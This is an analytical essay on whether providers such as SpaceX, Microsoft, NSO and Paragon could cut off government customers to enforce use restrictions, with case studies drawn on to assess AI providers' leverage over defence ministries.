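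Google's answer doesn't quite address the point. An acceptable use policy can govern a contract and still be unenforceable if another clause forbids the company to act when the customer breaks the policy. It is impossible to say whether that is the case here without the full contract, but the leaked documents describe such an arrangement in some detail, and neither company has published anything that contradicts them.

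If the reports are accurate, Nimbus is the clearest example of a provider being technically able to cut off a customer but not contractually allowed to. Google and Amazon own the data centres and could switch the service off in minutes, but they reportedly gave up the right to do so to win the contract. Microsoft also competed for the contract and lost, reportedly in part because it refused some of Israel's demands.

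## Equipment disabled from a distance

Contracts aside, a provider can enforce restrictions by cutting off service only if it can do so soon enough to matter. Makers of physical products have more experience with this than AI companies do, including some from wars.

A supplier can disable a product after delivery in three ways. With a switch, the supplier sends a command that stops the product. With a lapse, the product stops by itself unless the supplier renews something, such as a licence or a key. With starvation, the supplier withholds parts, repairs and updates, and the product deteriorates.

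A switch works only if the machine is connected when the command is sent, so an owner who expects the command can disconnect the machine first. Disconnecting doesn't prevent a lapse, because a disconnected machine can't receive its renewal. The expiring keys for encrypted weights would stop a model by lapse. Starvation needs no special engineering, but it can take years, and it affects every use of the machine, including uses the supplier doesn't object to.

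### Harvesters taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* reports that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and hauled some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. When the harvesters arrived, they would not start because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN relied on one unnamed contact, who did not say who had sent the command. Vaderstad, the Swedish maker of part of the stock, gave the account some support by commenting under the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022).

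The satellite tracking kept working, so the dealer could follow the machines to a village near Grozny but could not get them back. The thieves had apparently found consultants in Russia to work on the locks, and could sell the machines for parts even if the locks held. DW reported that some experts believed hackers could still get the machines working. Nobody seems to have reported whether the harvesters ever ran again.

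The dealer had lost the machines whether or not they started, and the manufacturers gave up almost nothing by locking them because the thieves were not customers. An AI provider that cuts off a defence ministry gives up a contract and makes an enemy of the ministry, so its decision is harder than the one in Melitopol.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a closer match for a hosted model. The user owns the dish, called a terminal, but it is useless without the satellites. SpaceX controls from its own computers which terminals can connect, where they can connect, and how fast they can be moving. It has restricted military use in Ukraine at least five times, counting unconfirmed reports.

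| When | Who lost service | Who decided | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Ukraine, near Crimea | Musk, who refused to extend coverage | Sea drones sent against the Russian fleet |
| Late September 2022 | Ukraine, in parts of the Kherson region | Musk, reportedly | All Starlink service in the area |
| February 2023 | Ukraine | SpaceX | Some control of attack drones |
| February 2026 | Russia | SpaceX and the Ukrainian government | Unregistered terminals, and any moving faster than 90 km/h |
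| October and November 2026 | Ukraine | Disputed | Military terminals moving above a speed limit |

In September 2022, Musk refused an emergency request to activate coverage at Sevastopol for a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said that activating it would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk said that he had switched off coverage as the drones approached, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction that it had never been on. Refusing to extend a service is easier than cutting it off, because the customer loses nothing it already had. The refusal stopped that attack, but Ukraine hit the fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones on 29 October 2022.

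Musk reportedly had working Starlink service switched off over Kherson during Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive. Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025) carries a Reuters investigation in which three people familiar with the command said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage. The affected areas included one near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to do so. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

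If the three people are right, a company stopped part of a Ukrainian army operation within hours on Musk's order. That would show that a company can cut off a customer whose service depends on a network the company runs. But Ukraine had not broken any rule. Musk reportedly feared that its advance would provoke a Russian nuclear strike. The blackout also only delayed the advance, since Ukraine took Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November.

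### Cutting off Russia's terminals

Russia never had a contract with SpaceX. Its troops used Starlink terminals that intermediaries had bought abroad, and by late 2025 were mounting them on drones. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how one Russian unit used such drones to attack moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas.

SpaceX could not turn off service across the area because Ukrainian troops were using the same satellites, The Washington Times (2026) noted. To help SpaceX tell the users apart, Ukraine's government provided a "whitelist" of terminals registered through a military platform or a civilian portal, and SpaceX deactivated the rest. This also caused problems for Ukrainian soldiers who had been slow to register privately bought terminals, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*.

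An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian command had collapsed, and a source on the Ukrainian general staff told Interfax-Ukraine that there were fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Both had an interest in reporting a dramatic result. About three weeks after the block began, Kolomychenko's *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (2026) predicted real trouble with drone video and the coordination of mobile units, but "not the collapse of command systems". Russian troops still had radios, had laid fibre-optic cable behind the front, and were looking for people in Ukraine to register terminals for them.

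This is the best example of a company taking a service away from a major military power, but Ukraine asked SpaceX for the block and identified the permitted users. Russia also couldn't retaliate as a customer ordinarily could, because it had no contract to cancel and no court where it could plausibly demand the service back.

### The speed limits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 Ukraine's own drones began losing their connections above 160 km/h. The next day the speed limit fell to between 60 and 80 km/h, and a day later it rose again, Meduza reports. The restrictions applied to Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX provides to governments. Its biggest customer is the Pentagon.

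*Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites a count of recorded hits on Russian equipment that fell on the first day to 71% below the previous month's average. A single day's count is noisy, but a fall that large is hard to attribute to chance. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Terminals that were stationary or moving slowly kept their connections, so crews tested how fast they could fly without losing the link and stayed below that speed, which made their drones easier to shoot down.

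A speed limit on SpaceX's terminals restricts air defence as well as attack, because the system can measure how fast a terminal is moving but not why. Russia's propeller-driven Shahed attack drones cruise at roughly 180 km/h, so an interceptor that loses its link at 160 km/h can't catch one from behind. Ukraine reported the same limit again in November, and Howard Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, quotes complaints about its effect on helicopters that track Shaheds as well as on strike drones.

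It is still unclear who ordered the limits on Starshield for Ukraine. Two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House, according to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop bombing Russian refineries. A senior US official said the president had made no such request, which left open whether someone around him had. Musk wrote that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. Reuters' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026) later relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Musk had given the order himself after discussing it with President Trump. Reuters could not verify the Journal's report.

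*The October Starshield cutoff in Ukraine bypassed the Pentagon* (Medoyid_ua, 2026), an anonymous blog post summarising an article in The Economist, says SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon warned that the company was breaching its contract. If confirmed, this account would matter a good deal, because it describes a company restricting a use that its biggest government customer was paying for, and that customer getting the restriction eased within days. The post is thin evidence by itself. It fits the Pentagon inspector general's decision not to investigate because the disruption was a contractual matter, reported in ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), though the decision could have other explanations.

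The October limits ended on the 24th. When Ukraine said in November that the limits were back, a SpaceX official told Altman's publication, "This is false." President Zelensky repeated the complaint later that month, according to NV's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*.

Kuragina judges that Ukraine has no full substitute for Starshield and would need years to build its own satellite network. The outage also hurt the supplier's side, because other governments noticed. Tucker (2026), in *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say*, includes the quotation "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it." Musk had promised in March 2025 that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, however much he disagreed with policy there. A government that compares this promise with the events of October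 has good reason to look for a second supplier, even if Musk did not give the order.

### The Newag trains

A condition already in a product's software can also stop it, with no command from outside. In 2022 several Impuls trains belonging to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a railway owned by a Polish regional government, would not move after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop, SPS, had won the maintenance work over the trains' manufacturer, Newag. SPS found nothing mechanically wrong, so it hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the trains' computers.

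The researchers published their findings in December 2023. They said the software would disable a train that had stood still for a long time, as trains do during a major overhaul. One version listed the map coordinates of competitors' workshops. Another train was set to report a compressor fault after a certain date, although the compressor was fine. The researchers found locks of this kind in several operators' trains. They also found ways to undo them, and the trains went back into service.

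Newag said it had never put intentional faults into its software, suggested that somebody else had tampered with the trains, and called the accusations a smear by competitors. It later sued SPS and the researchers, who say they read the code but did not change it. The researchers' account is more convincing, because an outside saboteur would have needed access to several operators' trains and a motive for sending repair work to Newag. But this is an inference about who wrote the code, and the researchers' analysis can't prove it directly.

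If the researchers are right, a supplier stopped a public body's trains for months without needing a connection to them. The railway was short of trains, and SPS faced penalties for returning them late. But the scheme depended on secrecy. Once the railway suspected a lock, it could hire people to look for one, and the manufacturer then had to answer to prosecutors and members of parliament. By contrast, a provider normally announces a use restriction in advance, so the Newag case is closer to the Pentagon's fear that Claude might contain a hidden backdoor.

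### The F-35 and its supply chain

Around 20 countries fly or have ordered the F-35, an American stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. In March 2025 the Trump administration paused weapons deliveries and intelligence for Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also remotely disable the jets it had sold to their countries. A spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but gave no evidence. The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no such switch, and Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea.

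The denials are believable because American pilots fly essentially the same aircraft, and any enemy who discovered a hidden switch could use it against them. The Hensoldt spokesman himself went on to say that cutting off access to the American mission planning system would be an easier way to keep the plane on the ground.

The dependence has several parts, and they would fail at different speeds. Before a mission, the crew loads data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars and missiles. American laboratories write most of these files. A jet with old files can still fly, but it is worse at recognising newer threats. An American-controlled logistics network tracks maintenance and parts, and its older version was designed to let a squadron work disconnected for about 30 days. Spare parts, which come from a shared pool managed by the US government, may be the tightest constraint. The supply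 chain was working normally when GAO reported in 2023 that American F-35s were fit to fly a mission only about 55% of the time and that more than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair.

Iran is the best evidence of how long a determined state can keep equipment working without its supplier's help. It received 79 American F-14 fighters before the 1979 revolution, after which the United States cut off parts and support. Iran still flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, and kept some going into the 2020s by smuggling parts, making its own and stripping some jets to repair others. From 2007 the Pentagon shredded its own retired F-14s, partly to keep their parts from reaching Iran. An F-35 depends far more on software and data, so it would probably decline faster, but nobody has tested this on a whole fleet.

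Buyers seem to regard the risk as real but tolerable. The chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee said in March 2025 that he regretted helping to choose the F-35, but in October Denmark announced that it would buy 16 more. Israel reduced the risk more than most buyers by negotiating the right to install its own electronics and do more of its own maintenance.

Only the US government has this leverage. Lockheed Martin can't decide to cut off supplies to the Belgian air force over how it uses its jets, and it would have to stop supplying Belgium if the US government ordered it to. An AI provider is in Lockheed Martin's position, with the added difficulty that the customer it wants to restrain may be the US government itself.

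### What a hosted model changes

A customer cut off from a hosted model has much less to work with than one whose equipment has been disabled. The thieves in Chechnya had harvesters to take apart, and SPS had trains whose computers it could read. A ministry that loses access has only its own files and the model's past answers. It never had a copy of the model, so it can't repair or retrain it. OpenAI is right that this is an advantage of cloud-only access. A model on a government's own machines is much more like the train. One on a classified network that the provider can't reach is like the F-35, because the provider can refuse to supply a successor but can't stop the version already there.

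The Russian terminals suggest how a state might regain access to a hosted model. Russian troops could use SpaceX's network without breaking into it if they got their terminals onto the list of permitted ones. Similarly, an agency that had lost its account could send its requests through another agency or a contractor. SpaceX could tell friendly terminals from hostile ones because Ukraine cooperated, but an AI provider would usually depend on the government it was trying to restrict to identify who was behind each account.

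If the provider of a hosted model can read requests, it can also restrict use more selectively than SpaceX could, because SpaceX had only a terminal's identity, location and speed to base its decisions on. The provider could in principle refuse to help an office select targets but still help it plan fuel deliveries. However, a cut-off might be less powerful for AI than it was for Starlink, because Ukraine had no comparable satellite service to switch to, while several companies sell models of roughly similar quality.

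None of these cases shows a company, acting alone, stopping a powerful state from a use it was determined to pursue. The reported Kherson order comes closest to a company acting alone, but it affected a country that was fighting for survival and relied on the service, and it caused only a delay. The block on Russia's terminals affected a powerful state, but the company had another state's help. The record is biased against successful threats, because a threat that worked would leave no outage to report. Companies have also seldom tried to stop a powerful state in this way.

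SpaceX once tried to impose a limit much like an AI company's use restriction. Kuragina recounts that in February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was limiting how far Ukraine could use Starlink to control attack drones. Ukraine could still use the service for communications. SpaceX ran the network, had technical means to enforce the limit, and was dealing with a customer that badly needed the service. But Ukraine still wanted to steer drones by satellite, and the Pentagon was willing to pay for a military service. In December 2024 it emerged that the Pentagon had ordered Starshield connections for 2,500 terminals in Ukraine, on top of an earlier 500. By the spring of 2026 Ukrainian drones were using SpaceX's satellites to hit moving vehicles, some of them hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

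## Cloud and software services withdrawn from governments

It is still unclear whether Musk or the White House slowed Ukraine's Starshield terminals in October 2026. The answer matters a good deal for the claim about AI providers. Company enforcement means cutting off a government for breaking the company's own rule, as OpenAI says it could do to the Pentagon, while home-state enforcement means cutting off a customer because the state whose laws the company must obey wants it to.

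A government can lose a cloud or software service because the provider enforces its own restrictions or because the provider's home government requires the withdrawal. Only the first kind of case shows whether a company can hold a government to limits. The second shows that a government can use its companies against foreigners, which does not help a company whose customer is its own government. Cloud and software companies have withdrawn services for both reasons in recent years, and Microsoft has been involved in both kinds of case.

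### The phone calls on Azure

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the American NSA. Its own servers could hold the calls of only the tens of thousands of Palestinians it classed as suspects. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, described how the unit had begun storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. People in the unit summed up the aim as "a million calls an hour".

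The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. They traced the project to a meeting in late 2021 at which the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for a separate area within Azure. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit every day to build it. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though an unknown share came from other army units. The archive of intercepted calls held as much as 8,000 terabytes, according to a later Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

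Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the archive for one. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known about the surveillance. It added that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for ten minutes. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing any data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found a few weeks later.

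In a 2022 opinion quoted by +972 Magazine, Israeli Justice Ministry lawyers warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. The unit went ahead anyway. It presumably thought a cut-off was unlikely or that it could cope with one, and it did cope when one came.

### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. In May 2025, it said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It reported finding no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken its terms of service. The company also said that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers or other devices, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies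 supply.

That statement supports OpenAI's preference for the cloud. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own servers, and the review missed them. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, attributes this partly to the company's sources: "those who knew most told the least".

*Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reports that Microsoft's inquiry later looked into divided loyalties among employees in Tel Aviv. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. The employees best placed to know what the customer was doing therefore also had the strongest reasons to keep quiet about it. Some of OpenAI's cleared engineers may have similarly divided loyalties, since people with clearances often come from the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

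On 15 August 2025, nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages between staff. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this kind of investigation.

Records like these can show that a customer stores a great deal of data in the Netherlands and runs AI services, but not whether a file contains a phone call. The review found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI. Microsoft's president, Smith, thanked the Guardian in a message to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, because the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy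 commitments". Microsoft had set this limit itself. It is not publicly known whether the company could have accessed the calls, since a cloud customer can encrypt files with keys that the host doesn't hold.

### What Microsoft disabled and what had already left

On 25 September 2025 Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services to a unit" of the ministry, including particular cloud storage and AI subscriptions. Microsoft did not name the unit, but the Guardian's sources said it was Unit 8200. They also said Microsoft had told Israeli officials late the previous week that the unit had broken the company's terms. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that it had used the services within the rules, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026.

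Irish Examiner reports that the unit appears to have moved its archive of calls out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, more than a month before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said it planned to put the calls on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli army did not respond to requests for comment. Microsoft later said the customer had ended up storing the data with another provider, but did not name it.

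Microsoft may have helped with the move. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025) describes a complaint that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent to Ireland's data protection regulator that December, with screenshots from Microsoft whistleblowers. The complaint alleges that the transfer began on 7 August, one day after publication, and that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once and opened its review only when the transfer was complete. Microsoft answered that customers own their data and can choose to move it, and that the move had not impeded its investigation. The regulator was still assessing the complaint when the article appeared.

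If all 8,000 terabytes left in the eight days between 7 August and the start of the review, the data moved at an average of about 93 gigabits per second, over 90 times the speed of a fast home fibre connection. A customer can't move data that fast without the host noticing and providing the capacity. If the allegation is right, Microsoft could have slowed the exit to months by leaving the transfer limits unchanged.

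All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* reports that the Israeli military said it had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, so losing access did not harm security. A military would probably say this whatever had happened, but Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* also relays several accounts that Unit 8200 had withdrawn its data in advance. It suggests that Microsoft probably gave some warning to protect its relationship with Israel.

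Most of the relationship continued. Microsoft went on protecting Israel from cyberattacks, and the rest of the Israeli military kept its access to other services. The June 2026 summary lists software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation among the things Microsoft still supplies to the ministry. According to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), a group of rights organisations published a letter in October 2025 asking Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses by the Israeli military.

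### After the cut-off

The dispute continued inside Microsoft into 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that a team from headquarters went to Israel to examine how the sales department dealt with the defence ministry and how other military units used Azure. The head of the Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left in May, as did several managers responsible for governance, and Microsoft temporarily put the office under its French subsidiary. Globes' sources say headquarters was worried about its legal exposure in Europe, where the servers were located.

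The ministry responded by turning to other suppliers. Globes cites estimates that military computing units moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google within a few months, leaving Microsoft mostly with desktop software. Amazon and Google reportedly accepted contract terms in Project Nimbus that make it hard for them to withdraw services as Microsoft did. The ministry's contract with Microsoft was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to renew it on a smaller scale.

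Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 with its findings unchanged. It promised a stricter review of national security contracts before signing them, periodic checks on whether its policies still fit a project, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It also said it would look at how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. These are sensible responses to the first review's failure because they give headquarters more ways to hear from employees, but none involves looking at what a customer stores.

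### How far the case supports the claim

Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from Israel's Unit 8200 is the best evidence that a company can enforce its own rule on a powerful state's security services. Microsoft wrote the rule, decided by itself that the unit had broken it, and switched off part of the service without asking a court or a government. IHRB thinks it may have been the first time since the start of the Gaza war that a major American technology company had withdrawn any product from the Israeli army.

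Microsoft's terms were easier to enforce because they plainly ban mass surveillance of civilians, much like the ban Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept. The Israeli army replied that it operates in accordance with international law, but this did not address whether it had broken Microsoft's ban.

The weakest of the six premises was that the provider can see how customers use its service. Microsoft hosted the archive for about three years and learned of it from a newspaper. An AI provider that reads and scores requests would see more, but a defence ministry protecting secrets will want the kind of privacy promise Microsoft gave.

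The cut-off also came too late. Fifty days passed between the first article and Smith's announcement, and the unit needed only a few of them to move its data. Unit 8200's main asset was its recordings, which it could copy and take to another company. A provider of a hosted AI model is in a stronger position, because the customer cannot copy the model and can use a warning only to find a substitute. Microsoft's AI services were the part of the package most like a hosted model, and the unit could not have moved them to Amazon. Nobody has reported how much losing them affected the unit.

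In this case, Microsoft risked fairly little revenue by enforcing its restrictions. In 2023 it estimated internally that the partnership with the unit would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total was $500 million, that averaged $100 million a year, less than 0.04% of Microsoft's annual revenue of $281.7 billion. Protests at its headquarters, worried investors and European privacy law also gave it reasons to act. Israel could move its business elsewhere, but it had no power over Microsoft comparable to the US government's.

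The case shows that a very large company can stop contributing to a use it has forbidden. But the surveillance apparently continued on someone else's computers, so the people whose calls the unit had recorded were probably no better off.

### NSO and the customers it disconnected

Spyware companies have more experience of disconnecting governments than cloud companies, because governments are their only customers. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, which secretly breaks into a phone and copies its messages, calls and location data. NSO's contracts limit its use to serious crime and terrorism. In its first transparency report, published in 2021, NSO said it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. In a later report, it said it had suspended or terminated six customer accounts in 2022 and 2023, which cost it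 $57 million.

NSO doesn't name these customers, so outsiders can't check the figures or find out what the agencies did afterwards. One case became public through the High Court in London, which found in 2021 that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed, had used Pegasus on the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers during a dispute over their children. NSO had passed on a warning to one of the lawyers in August 2020, and told the court it had ended the customer's contract. The sheikh denied involvement.

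The best evidence on how much control NSO kept comes from a 2019 lawsuit in which WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, accused NSO of using WhatsApp's servers to break into about 1,400 phones. NSO had long maintained that its customers alone operate Pegasus. But according to its own witnesses, quoted in filings that became public in November 2024, a customer entered the target's phone number and pressed "Install", and NSO's system did the rest, including choosing how to get into the phone. The filings also revealed that NSO had disconnected ten customers for abuse. NSO still maintained that clients operate the system and that its staff can't see the intelligence clients collect.

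Both descriptions could be accurate, in which case NSO controlled the attack but knew little about what it was used for. Every infection depended on tools that NSO had to keep repairing as phone makers and app companies broke them, so it could disable a customer quickly. But it generally learned who the targets were only after somebody complained and it asked the customer for the system's logs.

NSO's control also made it responsible for what its customers did. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton held the company liable for the hacking. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages in May 2025. Hamilton later cut the award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. An AI provider that publicly claims to control how a military uses its model should expect lawyers to cite that claim against it when something goes wrong.

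NSO also built at least one limit into the product. It says Pegasus can't target phones with American numbers, and in 2021 the Guardian reported that it had blocked British numbers too, after the Dubai case. Blocks like these work without anyone having to judge a customer's motives, but they depend on the phone's country code, not on who is using it. That December, Reuters reported that someone had used NSO's spyware on the iPhones of at least nine US State Department employees who were based in Uganda or worked on the country. The block didn't protect them because their phones had foreign numbers.

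NSO could not always make a disconnection last, either. It needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry for each government it serves. The New York Times reported that NSO cancelled its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then resumed work there the next year with the Israeli government's encouragement. The newspaper also reported that the Saudi licence expired in 2020 and the system began to fail because NSO could no longer maintain it. The Saudi crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the defence ministry had NSO turn Pegasus back on. If this account is right, NSO never had full control over whether to serve Saudi Arabia.

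### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as the spyware maker that enforced its rules. It said it sold its product, Graphite, only to democracies and did not allow them to use it on journalists or activists. On 31 January 2025, WhatsApp announced that it had found Graphite attacks on about 90 users. Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a group that rescues migrants at sea, were among those who said WhatsApp had warned them. Within a week, the Guardian and Haaretz reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy because Italy had broken its terms.

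The two sides have never agreed on what happened. The Italian government first told parliament that nobody had cancelled anything and that the system was still running. It then said that it and Paragon had agreed to suspend the service while the authorities investigated. In June Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, reported that the agencies had lawfully used Graphite on Casarini and a colleague, with the required authorisation. It found no sign that they had used it on Cancellato. It said the two sides suspended the contracts in February and later agreed to end them.

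Paragon gave Haaretz a different account a few days later. It said it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato, and had ended the contracts because the authorities declined. Italy's intelligence department confirmed that it had turned down the offer. It said that letting a foreign company run the check would have exposed secret work and damaged its standing with other services. The same week, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab published forensic evidence of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. They did not say which government was responsible.

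Paragon had to ask because, according to Copasir, each use of Graphite leaves a record that the customer can't delete, but the records are stored on the customer's own server, where Paragon can't read them. Paragon could therefore stop the service, but it couldn't find out on its own whether it had a reason to.

Paragon says it dealt with this by treating a refused inspection as sufficient grounds for leaving. The US Commerce Department similarly threatened to blacklist Chinese companies if their government blocked its checks. An AI provider's contract could let it request the logs of a suspicious project, to be read by somebody both sides trust, and suspend the service if the customer refuses. The provider would then have to prove only that it had asked. But an honest agency with real secrets may also refuse.

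Paragon gave up two customers in Italy, a middle-sized country, shortly after an American investment firm agreed to buy the company. Paragon was seeking business in the United States, where its reputation for restraint was valuable. Italy has a well-established spyware industry and could replace Graphite, Paragon's spyware, although nobody has shown that it did.

### Cut-offs that a government ordered

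In March 2025 Ukraine lost access to satellite images that it used to find Russian positions and assess damage. The images came from Maxar, an American company, through a programme run by the Pentagon's National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Trump administration had just halted military aid and intelligence for Ukraine to press it into peace talks. On 7 March Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in the programme, and said that its contracts with other customers had not changed.

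The suspension lasted less than a week. On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington lifted the halt on intelligence. Ukraine did what the other side wanted more clearly than the customers in the other cases, although the loss of images was a small part of the pressure compared with the loss of weapons and intelligence. Ukraine had not broken any Maxar rule, and the suspension was not Maxar's decision. Maxar could perhaps have sold Ukraine images directly, outside the government programme, but this would have been risky for a company that depends on Pentagon contracts and needs a federal licence for its satellites.

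The case of the International Criminal Court in The Hague is less clear. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister. The sanctions bar American companies from providing services to Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

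Microsoft said in June that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. The denial applies only to the court as a whole, since Khan did lose his Microsoft services. It is unclear who closed his account, since the court's own administrators could have done it to protect everybody else's access. In either case the cause was an American sanctions order, not a Microsoft policy. Despite the sanctions, in July 2025 the judges rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

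Nayara Energy is a company, so its case is only indirect evidence about governments, but it is a useful comparison because the facts are clearer. Nayara runs one of India's largest oil refineries and is 49% owned by Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025. Four days later, its employees lost their Microsoft email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that it had paid for the licences, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the service within two days, before the court had ruled.

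In this case the pressure on Microsoft, a US company, came from a foreign authority. Microsoft does so much business in Europe that it treated European sanctions as binding on a customer in India. Nayara went on refining Russian oil, and it could turn to a court in India, where Microsoft also has a large business to protect.

### Whose rule the company enforced

The table puts the cases side by side. "Strength" means the customer's strength against that particular supplier.

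| Case | Who decided | Customer's strength | What the customer lost | How long | What happened to the disputed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft, under its own terms | Considerable: it had other suppliers | Some storage and AI services | No reported restoration | Reportedly moved to another cloud |
| NSO and unnamed agencies | NSO, under licences from Israel | Varied | All use of Pegasus | Usually unknown; Saudi Arabia got it back | Unknown |
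| Paragon and Italy | Disputed: Paragon alone, or both sides | Moderate: it had domestic alternatives | All use of Graphite | Permanent, as far as is known | Unknown; Italy denies targeting Cancellato |
| Maxar and Ukraine | The US government | Weak: it was at war and relied on US help | Images from one programme | Less than a week | Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| Microsoft and the International Criminal Court | The US government, through sanctions | Weak: it had no market or army | One official's account | No reported restoration | The warrants stayed in force |
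| Microsoft and Nayara | Microsoft, in response to EU sanctions | Moderate: it had a national court to turn to | Email and other office services | About eight days | Refining continued |

Microsoft acted faster to comply with sanctions than to enforce its own rule. It took 50 days to act on that rule against Unit 8200, with an outside law firm involved and under considerable public pressure, and it discussed the decision with the customer. It cut off Nayara four days after the European sanctions, apparently without notifying it. The customers' importance explains some of the difference. But under sanctions, a company also knows exactly whom to cut off, so it doesn't have to find a breach, prove it or defend its reading of a contract, and it faces penalties if it delays.

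By enforcing their restrictions, companies at least ended their own part in the disputed conduct, and there is no sign that Microsoft or Paragon restored service. Enforcement has not visibly changed what customers did with other tools.

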